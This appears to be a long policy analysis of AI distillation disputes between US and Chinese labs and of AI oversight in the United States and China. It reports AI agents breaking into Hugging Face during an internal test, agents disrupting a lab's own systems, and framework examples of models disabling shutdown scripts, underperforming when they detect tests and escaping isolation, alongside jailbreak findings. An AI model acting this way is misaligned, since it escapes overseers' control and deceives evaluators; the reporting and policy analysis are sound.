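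According to the agencies, the companies buy access through grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from. Moonshot allegedly used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By mid-2026, Z.ai had allegedly taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026).

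The American labs had made similar claims earlier. In February, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) then attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges between April and June.

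China's commerce ministry answered the agencies on 9 September, calling the accusation groundless and distillation a neutral technique that everyone uses, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. It also accused Washington of double standards, because American companies' reports describe distilling Chinese models. Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* adds that the agencies gave no evidence. Lin reports that Moonshot attributed Kimi K3's gains to changes in its architecture and denied that they came from distillation.

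The charge of double standards is partly fair. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions on the Chinese labs, acknowledges that American labs trained their models on material scraped from the internet, possibly violating others' rights. But the ministry's reply does not address the fake accounts, the most specific part of Anthropic's claim.

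The agencies' advisory also has odd details. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later updates to those two models, but the copying period they give still ended before GPT-5's release. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. None of this disproves the main accusation, but it is a reason to distrust the details until the agencies publish their evidence.

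The documents Reuters found are firmer evidence, because in them Chinese researchers openly describe using OpenAI's answers. They establish that the practice is common, but not that it happens on the scale the agencies allege.

### Whether copies lose the safeguards

Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's protections. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, went further in April, saying distillation lets foreign actors deliberately strip out security measures, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor Kratsios published a test of these claims.

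The reasoning behind the claim is partly sound. If a lab trains a model on Claude's answers to a million programming questions, the model learns to program, but the answers include few refusals for it to imitate, and the lab would probably delete those as useless. The model also doesn't inherit Anthropic's filters or account checks, which aren't part of the answers.

A lab that copies a US model can still train the student model to refuse harmful requests. Z.ai is one of the companies accused of copying, yet CAISI found that its GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests. That finding is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's warning that dangerous abilities may spread with "many protections stripped out entirely". DeepSeek's easily jailbroken R1 fits the warning better. Neither result isolates the effect of copying, since a lab that neglects safety would produce a poorly protected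 model whether or not it copied Claude.

Anthropic's own account also shows that a lab can copy restrictions if it wants them. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. A lab could use the same method to train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons.

Just Security cites academic and industry research suggesting that distillation can erode safety training. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of the same model, only one of them on an American model's answers, give both the same refusal training, and compare how they respond to attacks. Until someone does this with a current Chinese model, the claim that distillation itself makes models less safe is plausible but unproven.

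### How much Chinese labs depend on American models

The evidence that Chinese labs copy US models is stronger than the evidence that they need to. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between US and Chinese models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Just Security acknowledges that outsiders can't easily measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model.

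The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation offsets half of the 13-month lag expected from the chip gap. This probably overstates the effect of copying. Half of 13 months is the whole difference between the expected lag and the actual one, so better engineering would have contributed nothing.

The amount of copied text isn't a good guide either. If an average exchange contains 2,000 tokens, a figure invented for illustration, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contain 300 million tokens and MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contain 26 billion. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens, so these models can't get their basic knowledge from the copied answers. But a small number of excellent examples can make a large difference in post-training, as the Shanghai researchers' 10,750 examples were meant to do. Anthropic can also count only the traffic to Claude that it detects.

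The most direct evidence comes from the autumn of 2026, when American labs got better at blocking distillation. Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the new defences were part of the reason. Another source told Reuters that the defences had also slowed Moonshot, and that the company had turned to distilling models from Google and Meta, which suggests that it needed American models' answers.

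These sources are unnamed, however, and the restriction on rented chips took effect in the same month. Z.ai also still released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, in late November. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested a way to separate the two causes. He told Lin that blocking distillation should first slow the smaller updates between major releases, which rely on post-training, while a shortage of rented chips should mostly delay large pre-training runs. If Chinese labs with enough chips for post-training still struggle to improve their models in the coming months, the case that they depend on distillation will be much stronger.

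For now, it is reasonable to think that copying has sped up Chinese labs, especially in programming and agents, where Anthropic says they focused. But nobody has shown that they would have made little progress without it.

### Where the risk comes from

Even modest dependence on American models complicates the comparison between the two countries. Suppose an American lab builds a model in January 2027 that can break into a common type of banking software. By the Institute for Progress's figures, a Chinese lab that copies American models would match it in mid-July, and one that doesn't would take until February 2028. If the Chinese lab publishes its weights at once, copying gives criminals the ability almost seven months earlier.

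Both labs contributed to the danger in those months. The American lab developed the ability and sold access to it, and the Chinese lab copied it and gave it away. After February 2028 the American contribution matters much less, since the Chinese lab would have developed the ability by then anyway. People who consider American labs the greater danger can therefore cite some of the harm from Chinese models as support for their view, but not all of it, because Moonshot still decides how well to protect Kimi and whether to publish it.

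American labs can reduce their share of the risk by waiting longer to release a dangerous model or by making it harder to copy. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told The Korea Times that after years of controlling chips, Washington is discovering that it may have to treat the outputs of US models as technology transfer too.

The three agencies recommend that labs subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, and Help Net Security notes that labs can do this without notifying the user. But an honest customer can look like a copier. A security company that sends Claude thousands of similar questions about its clients' code might unknowingly receive worse answers and leave flaws unrepaired.

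## Oversight of AI labs in the United States

No federal law requires American labs to test models for dangerous abilities, report the results or wait for approval before a release. But the federal government can still intervene. In June 2026, it used export control powers to force one of the strongest American models offline within hours. Several states have also passed their own AI safety laws.

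### What the federal government can ask for

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety-test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no binding federal requirement has replaced it.

Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 targeted state laws instead. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. The privacy group EPIC argues that a president can't cancel a state statute by executive order, and Congress has passed no law that does so. Federal pressure may still lead states to weaken their laws. In May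 2026 Colorado replaced its law on AI discrimination with a milder one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. But that law covered decisions such as hiring, and the states with frontier safety laws have kept them.

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals with dangerous models directly, but participation is voluntary and a lab that declines breaks no law. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may give the government exclusive access to a new model for up to 30 days before a wider release. Keeping the benchmark secret makes some sense, since attackers could learn from a published one which abilities worry the agency. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the threshold is sound.

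CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is in a similar position. It started under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. By June 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to let it review their models. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised the centre, so a later administration could probably shrink or redirect it without a vote. No law requires a lab to delay a release because of CAISI's findings.

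The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has more legal force. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The FTC can demand internal documents, and it has long treated false claims about AI as deception. A lab that breaks a published safety promise therefore takes a legal risk that a lab with no promise avoids. This helps hold Anthropic to its word, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

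The day before, Trump and six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Biden had obtained comparable promises from seven companies in July 2023, including outside security tests before release. An auditor with real access could still find problems that a company has missed, but a company that ignored the auditor would face no penalty other than embarrassment.

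### The suspension of Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with safeguards against hacking, and gave a smaller group access to Mythos without some of those safeguards.

On 12 June 2026, soon after Fable's launch, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Bloomberg's account in Business Standard, reports that he demanded that Anthropic get a licence before providing either model to any foreign national anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes.

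Under these laws, letting a foreign citizen in San Francisco use a controlled technology also counts as an export (a "deemed export"), so the order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic did not try to sort its customers by nationality and switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

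Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic published its own account the same day, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company believed that officials had heard of a jailbreak, and said they had offered only spoken evidence of it. The jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company said that if this were enough to recall a model, no frontier lab could release anything.

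Officials gave a different account. An administration official told Axios, as quoted by 9to5Mac, that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. The administration had also tried and failed to stop the release beforehand. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problems. Anthropic had an interest in making the flaw sound small, but it says it never received detailed written evidence, and the official version is hard to check without it.

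The dispute ended quickly. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos again, according to Fortune (2026). Four days later it lifted the controls on both models in return for security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Customers began to get Fable back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce, and Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

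Fable returned with a new filter that mistakenly flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has reported this fairly, the government's testers thought well of the protections in place when Lutnick issued his order.

The US government can therefore stop an American model quickly, but export law is poorly suited to this. Officials acted because another company told them about the flaw, and no law would have required Anthropic to do so. The power also depends on foreigners having access. It can disrupt work inside a lab that employs many foreigners, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for checking how the lab runs its own tests. A month later, during one of OpenAI's own tests, its agents broke into Hugging Face.

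The arrangement also makes it hard for labs to plan. In late June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) calls the situation an "ad hoc regulatory environment". Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law by Congress and based on technical facts. The company was already fighting with the administration. The Nation Thailand's *US orders Anthropic to halt foreign access to top AI models* reports that the Pentagon had listed it as a supply-chain risk in March. Without a published standard, outsiders can't easily tell whether the government is making a safety decision or continuing that fight.

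### What the states require

The state laws are duller and more predictable. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) sets out the main ones:

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework | Publish a framework for catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
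| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish safety information and report incidents to a new state office | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Pay for a yearly independent audit of compliance with their safeguards | Audits from 2028 |

An operation here is one arithmetic step in training. A cluster of 30,000 H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed would need about three months to do 10^26 operations, so the laws don't affect universities and small startups. In September 2026, California added SB 813 and a companion bill, which outline a scheme for independent audits of AI systems.

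The fines are small compared with a large lab's revenue. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, and New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic, with annual revenue of about $65 billion, takes in $1 million roughly every eight minutes. A lab would probably worry more about the publicity, or about a court case in which the violation served as evidence of negligence.

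A bigger weakness is that SB 53 lets each company write the framework it is held to. This improves on the Accord by turning a voluntary policy into one a state can enforce, but a company can reduce its legal obligations by writing a weaker framework. Anthropic reduced what California could hold it to when it softened its promise to pause.

Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed. Their involvement probably made the laws workable, and it may also explain why the laws require little that the two companies weren't already doing. The laws should have more effect on less careful developers. For example, an auditor would at least have to ask xAI each year how its test results affect its release decisions.

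None of these laws requires a lab to get permission before releasing a model. States would struggle to run a permission system well because they lack the federal government's access to intelligence about foreign hackers and to classified test methods.

### The FRONTIER Act and the new Congress

The main attempt at a federal law comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June 2026 they published a 269-page draft. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), it would have created the first comprehensive federal regime for AI. They then split up the draft and introduced the safety part as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

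*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes a bill that would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. The government would license private organisations to do the audits. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, explains that the bill doesn't fix a testing method in law. Auditors would compete to find better methods, and the government could revoke the licence of an auditor whose work failed in practice. Labs might look for a lenient auditor, so the quality of the audits would depend heavily on how readily the government revoked licences.

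Fathom supports the bill but wanted it to let the government make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the bill the strongest set of federal AI rules yet proposed, but doubted that Congress would pass it without weakening it.

The bill's sponsors have since diverged over state law. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) quotes Section 9(b) of the original bill, which would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the bill would also have federalised the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November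 Trahan published an outline that would instead let any stricter state law stand. It would also set up an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let federal officials order a developer to fix inadequate safeguards.

Lau and colleagues report that her version adds audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't endorsed the changes. She had not released the full text by the end of November. The original bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, when Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

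Representative Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before he joins the House Democratic leadership in January. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most expensive systems and to report incidents within 15 days. The Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order would cost a company up to $20 million a day, about a ninth of what Anthropic earns in a day.

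Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill would not have covered the break-in. The bill covers only incidents that happen outside "structured testing" and involve systems that a company offers to others. The break-in started during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 with Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The law firm expects pressure for frontier safety rules but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. Democrats would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators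 and up to 31 House Republicans to override a veto by Trump.

### Whether regulation would hand the lead to China

Trump opposes federal limits mainly because he thinks they would let China win. Representative Erin Houchin, who backed the June draft, has a narrower concern. She said in a statement on the draft, quoted by FedScoop, that a patchwork of 50 state laws could make the country fall behind.

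Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI risk, estimated the cost of such rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal, which mostly require large labs to publish policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report the results. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do such tests, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large lab to do the same, which is at most 0.1% of the $25 billion to $75 billion needed to train a model like GPT-6. People at the labs told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1% of the training cost instead. He added another 1% for the next round of demands.

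Alexander concludes that a tenfold American advantage in computing power would shrink to about 9.8-fold. If each doubling of computing power adds about three months to the American lead, as the Institute for Progress's figures imply, this 2% loss would shorten it by about three days. Even if his estimate of the first 1% is ten times too low, the loss would be about two weeks.

The percentage depends heavily on his large training budget. For a $2.5 billion run, the same $25 million would be 1% of the budget, and the same tenfold allowance would bring the total to 10%.

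Delay is the larger problem. The 1% includes some allowance for it, but a share of training costs is a poor measure of lost time. A rule that held back every new model for 30 days, the maximum in Trump's voluntary scheme, could shorten the US lead in public models by a month, ten times the loss implied by Alexander's 2%. The real effect would be smaller, because during those 30 days the lab could keep using the model for research and Chinese labs couldn't copy it.

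His estimate also leaves out the cost of a model failing the test. A rule that never stops a release costs little but doesn't do much. A rule that sometimes makes a lab spend three months repairing its safeguards could cost far more than 2%, though only when the tests have found something worth repairing. Labs already bear some of these costs without any law. OpenAI paused its strongest models after its agents escaped, and Fable's customers lost 19 days to an order that no AI safety statute required.

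Alexander correctly expected the next demands to be outside audits and location checks for chips, but politicians have since gone well beyond those. Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes federal charters that AI companies would have to renew every ten years, with approval from Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, meaning systems that surpass people at most tasks. Trump's objection is weak against SB 53, but it would be strong against such a ban if the United States alone adopted and enforced it, because China could eventually take the lead.

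The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all of it from taxes on the growth that faster AI adoption would bring. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI rules in general. Lawmakers introduced 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, most of them unrelated to frontier safety. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argues that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most. That is a fair point about laws on hiring software or age checks, but a company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations can also afford to comply with three statutes.

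Alexander similarly distinguishes rules for those who use AI from rules for the labs that build it. He thinks China hopes to win by using AI in factories, drones and public services, so rules that discourage hospitals and small firms from using AI could help China more than rules for OpenAI would. He also finds it odd that David Sacks, while at the White House, fought safety rules because of China but also worked to loosen chip controls.

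Safety rules might even lengthen the American lead. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased weights from theft. If a rule like this lowered the chance that China steals a leading American model by two percentage points, and a theft would erase a seven-month lead (about 210 days), the rule would save about four days on average. That is slightly more than would be lost to Alexander's 2%. The two-point figure is invented, and reporting on security doesn't make the weights secure. But the example shows why Alexander says nobody yet knows whether such rules would help or hurt the American position.

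### How much the missing duties matter

The lack of a federal law probably adds only a little risk at the most careful American labs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already test their models and publish much of what they find. Under SB 53, California can now punish a large developer that ignores its own safety framework, so a federal copy of that law would change these labs' behaviour very little.

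A legal requirement to test matters more for labs that do the minimum, because voluntary testing only covers labs that agree to it. It also matters more for a careful lab when a competitor has just released a better model and the safety team wants more time, because a legal duty is harder to drop than a promise.

Liability fills some of the gap, since a company whose agent breaks into someone else's systems can expect to be sued. Criminal law helps less. The Los Angeles Times remarks that the actions of OpenAI's agents would amount to a string of felonies if a person had committed them, but hacking laws generally require intent, and nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Lawsuits also work badly for the largest harms. A company can't pay more than it and its insurers have, so a lab facing a small chance of a trillion-dollar disaster has less to lose than the public does.

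The widest gap in oversight is that no federal agency has a duty to examine how labs contain their most capable systems during internal testing, before release. The federal government has shown that it can force the withdrawal of a public model, and states can read what companies publish, but the worst known American incident began during internal testing. Mandatory audits of the kind the FRONTIER Act proposes could reduce that risk if they covered internal tests as well as finished products. The Kill Switch bill in its present form would not reduce it.

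## Oversight of AI labs in China

Before a Chinese company opens a chatbot to the public in China, it must test the model's answers and file the results with the internet regulator. Once the service is running, the company must label what the model produces. The United States has no such national requirement. But most of the Chinese duties begin when a service reaches the public, and OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face during a test inside a lab.

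The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also runs much of the country's online censorship. It shares responsibility for AI with the police, the industry ministry and several other departments. China has no general AI law. Experts have drafted some, as Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* noted in October 2026, but the government has preferred to add AI to existing laws. It did this in January 2026 with an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law. *AI Safety in China* describes the amendment as mainly a policy signal, because it gives AI developers no new binding duties.

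### From training to public release

Chinese rules cover a chatbot's training data and some kinds of AI research, but they don't require a lab to test whether its model can break into a computer network. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the CAC and six other departments issued in July 2023, require labs to use lawful sources of training data and to have a legal basis for using personal information. Under a technical standard, labs also shouldn't collect data from a source if more than 5% of its material is illegal or harmful. Separate rules from 2023 require ethics committees to review some AI research, such as work on highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people.

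The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a lab that keeps its model internal can skip the rest of the process.

To launch a chatbot, a lab must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which passes the application to Beijing. This applies to any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and officials treat nearly every general chatbot as such a service. The process works like licensing, although its Chinese name means "filing". Baidu presented its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after the regulator had cleared it. By the end of 2024, the CAC had accepted 302 services.

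The tests come from a standard that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published in February 2024. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The lab has to pass three tests of the model's answers:

1. It writes at least 2,000 questions covering the 31 risks and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
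2. It takes at least 300 questions that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of them.
3. It takes at least 300 questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system and history. The model may refuse at most 5%.

The third test keeps a lab from passing with a chatbot that won't discuss politics at all. The lab can run the tests itself or hire someone to do it.

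A revised version became a national standard in November 2025. It is formally optional, but regulators use it to judge applications, so a lab that ignored it would probably not get its chatbot approved. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the CAC's standards apply the language of AI safety to practices that fit the Party's existing control of information. The first group of risks supports that reading because it begins with content that incites people to overthrow the state.

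The 2024 standard also directed developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it included no tests for these behaviors.

### After the launch

Once the chatbot is running, Chinese rules require the lab to stop illegal output, retrain the model to prevent more of it, and report it to the authorities. If a user does something illegal with the service, the lab must warn or cut off the user, keep records and report the case. A closed American lab may choose to do the same under its own policy.

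Since September 2025, AI services have also had to label their output. Some labels must be visible or audible, such as a line of text on a video. Others are stored in the file's metadata and identify the company that generated it. The CAC enforces these rules with the industry ministry, the police and the broadcasting regulator. Labels help people recognise faked videos, but they do not stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent.

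A lab that offers a virtual companion also comes under the rules for human-like services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The December 2025 draft would have required these services to remind users to take a break after two hours and to hand the conversation to a human if a user talked about suicide. It would also have required a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (*South China Morning Post*, 2026) reported that the two companies were withdrawing products before the deadline. The rules address everyday harm to lonely or young users, and the United States has no comparable federal law.

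A serious accident also triggers the cybersecurity incident-reporting measures, which took effect in November 2025. Most companies have four hours to tell the provincial CAC office about an incident above a set level, such as one that costs more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000) or exposes the data of more than a million people. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. A company that conceals an incident faces a heavier penalty, but one that took sensible precautions and reported on time may escape punishment.

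These deadlines are much shorter than the 15 days in the American Kill Switch bill. But the measures cover damage to networks and data in general, so they may miss early signs of dangerous AI behaviour. DeepSeek's agents brought down some of the company's own systems during training. If the repairs had cost 200,000 yuan, the company would probably not have had to tell anyone, even though the same behaviour in a stronger model could be dangerous. Colville notes that companies report incidents to the authorities and are not required to inform the public.

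### Penalties

The Interim Measures contain no fines of their own. An early draft allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan, but the final text refers officials to other laws on data and cybersecurity. Where those laws don't apply, officials can warn a company, criticise it publicly or order it to fix the problem. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they can suspend the service. The amended Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the worst violations, compared with California's limit of $1 million.

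In practice, Chinese officials seem to punish many small operators. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the Cyberspace Administration of China said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed 960,000 pieces of content and acted against 3,700 accounts. In 2024, after an AI writing site produced banned content, a district office in Chongqing gave its operator a warning and suspended the writing tool for 15 days.

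That is far more enforcement than any American AI safety law has produced, but the cases concerned content, missing labels and services that had not filed. A lab that saw them would learn to filter its chatbot's political answers, but would have little reason to pay biologists to test whether the model could help with a pathogen.

### Guidance on agents and loss of control

China's official guidance covers much more than its binding rules. On 8 May 2026, the CAC and other departments issued opinions on AI agents, which set out safety principles and a plan to sort agents by risk. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, an analysis by lawyers, calls the opinions a policy document that shows where regulation is heading. For now, companies are liable for their agents mostly under existing law. If a shop's agent is only meant to look up orders but can also issue refunds, and an attacker tricks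 it into issuing one, the shop may be liable for giving it too much access.

The broadest guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency's website, says that research institutes and companies helped to write version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance. That version came out on 14 September 2026, less than two weeks before Xi Jinping's summit with Trump.

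TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) directly addresses loss of control. It warns that a model may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around protections, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities and refuse users' instructions. A box of examples describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed a test, and models that broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their test scores. The box names no company, but the last example closely matches OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

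The preface also raises the possibility that AI that improves itself could develop faster than people can foresee or control. These pages are evidence against the claim by American critics that Beijing cares only about censorship. They also show that Chinese officials have been warned.

The framework also includes concerns quite different from these warnings. It counts foreign export controls among AI's inherent safety risks, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software, and it makes promoting innovation the first priority. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* points out that the Chinese list covers ideological security and foreign influence on public opinion as well as the catastrophic risks that American lawmakers discuss. A Chinese official who says that AI safety is improving may therefore be referring to something an American engineer wouldn't call AI safety.

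SemiAnalysis, the firm that counted Chinese labs' safety disclosures, found no mandatory duties in China that depend on how capable a model is. The framework's text is consistent with that finding. It recommends grading risks by an AI system's level of intelligence, where people use it and how widely. OhmyNews reports that the scale has five levels, but a lab doesn't break the law by ignoring the grade. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview from state television, the host says the framework is not compulsory law, and the guest, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, replies that it is a yardstick regulators can use when they supervise companies.

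Wen's point matters because guidance in China can carry more weight than the same guidance would in the United States. The content tests are also formally optional, but labs follow them because they need approval to launch. If the CAC started asking applicants how their models behave when the models detect a test, the framework could become nearly as binding as the content standard without any new law. A lab could still avoid the question by not launching the model in China.

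The guidance on agents is also practical. According to OhmyNews, an appendix recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, having a person approve risky actions, and cancelling the agent's credentials when it is no longer in use. These controls could have limited several of the known incidents. They would also make it easier for a lab to trace an action to a particular agent and shut that agent down.

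### What the rules leave out

The Chinese rules leave large gaps in their coverage of training, internal use and released weights. If the Hangzhou lab ran 1,000 agents in a hacking test and they broke into a company in Germany, no official would have had to approve the test or check the containment beforehand, because the model wasn't offered to the public. Chinese criminal and cybersecurity law would apply afterwards, and the lab might have to report the incident. The weakness is almost the same in the United States, where no federal agency has to examine internal tests.

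Model weights are harder for the CAC to control than chatbots. A lab that offers a chatbot in China must file the service, and companies that build public chatbots there on the lab's weights must file or register their own. But if the lab uploads the weights to an American site such as Hugging Face, people outside China can download them, and the Interim Measures were not written for those users. The rules therefore protect Chinese users more than foreign ones.

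Chinese authorities acknowledge in Framework 3.0 that people can remove or weaken an open model's protections and that its developer can't repair every copy. A year earlier, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had found growing concern about the abuse of open models in version 2.0. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider open distribution of those models an unacceptable risk. However, officials may have allowed the releases without examining the models closely.

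Beijing has reasons to accept some risk. Open models put Chinese technology into products around the world and may win goodwill in countries that can't afford American models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that the government may introduce a tiered system, which could let labs keep publishing ordinary models while officials scrutinize the most dangerous ones more closely. China also introduced new AI export controls in October 2026, though Concordia AI wrote that these would not end open-weight releases.

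### Why so many rules haven't produced strong safeguards

In a late-2025 essay, the China Media Project asked why China, despite its commitment to regulating AI, was behind the United States on blocking dangerous requests. One scientist had told *Nature* that DeepSeek was the most regulated AI company in the world, but DeepSeek's own technical papers showed that jailbreaks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. The company said an added "risk control system" solved the problem. However, the project's staff got weapons instructions from the chatbot on DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably running.

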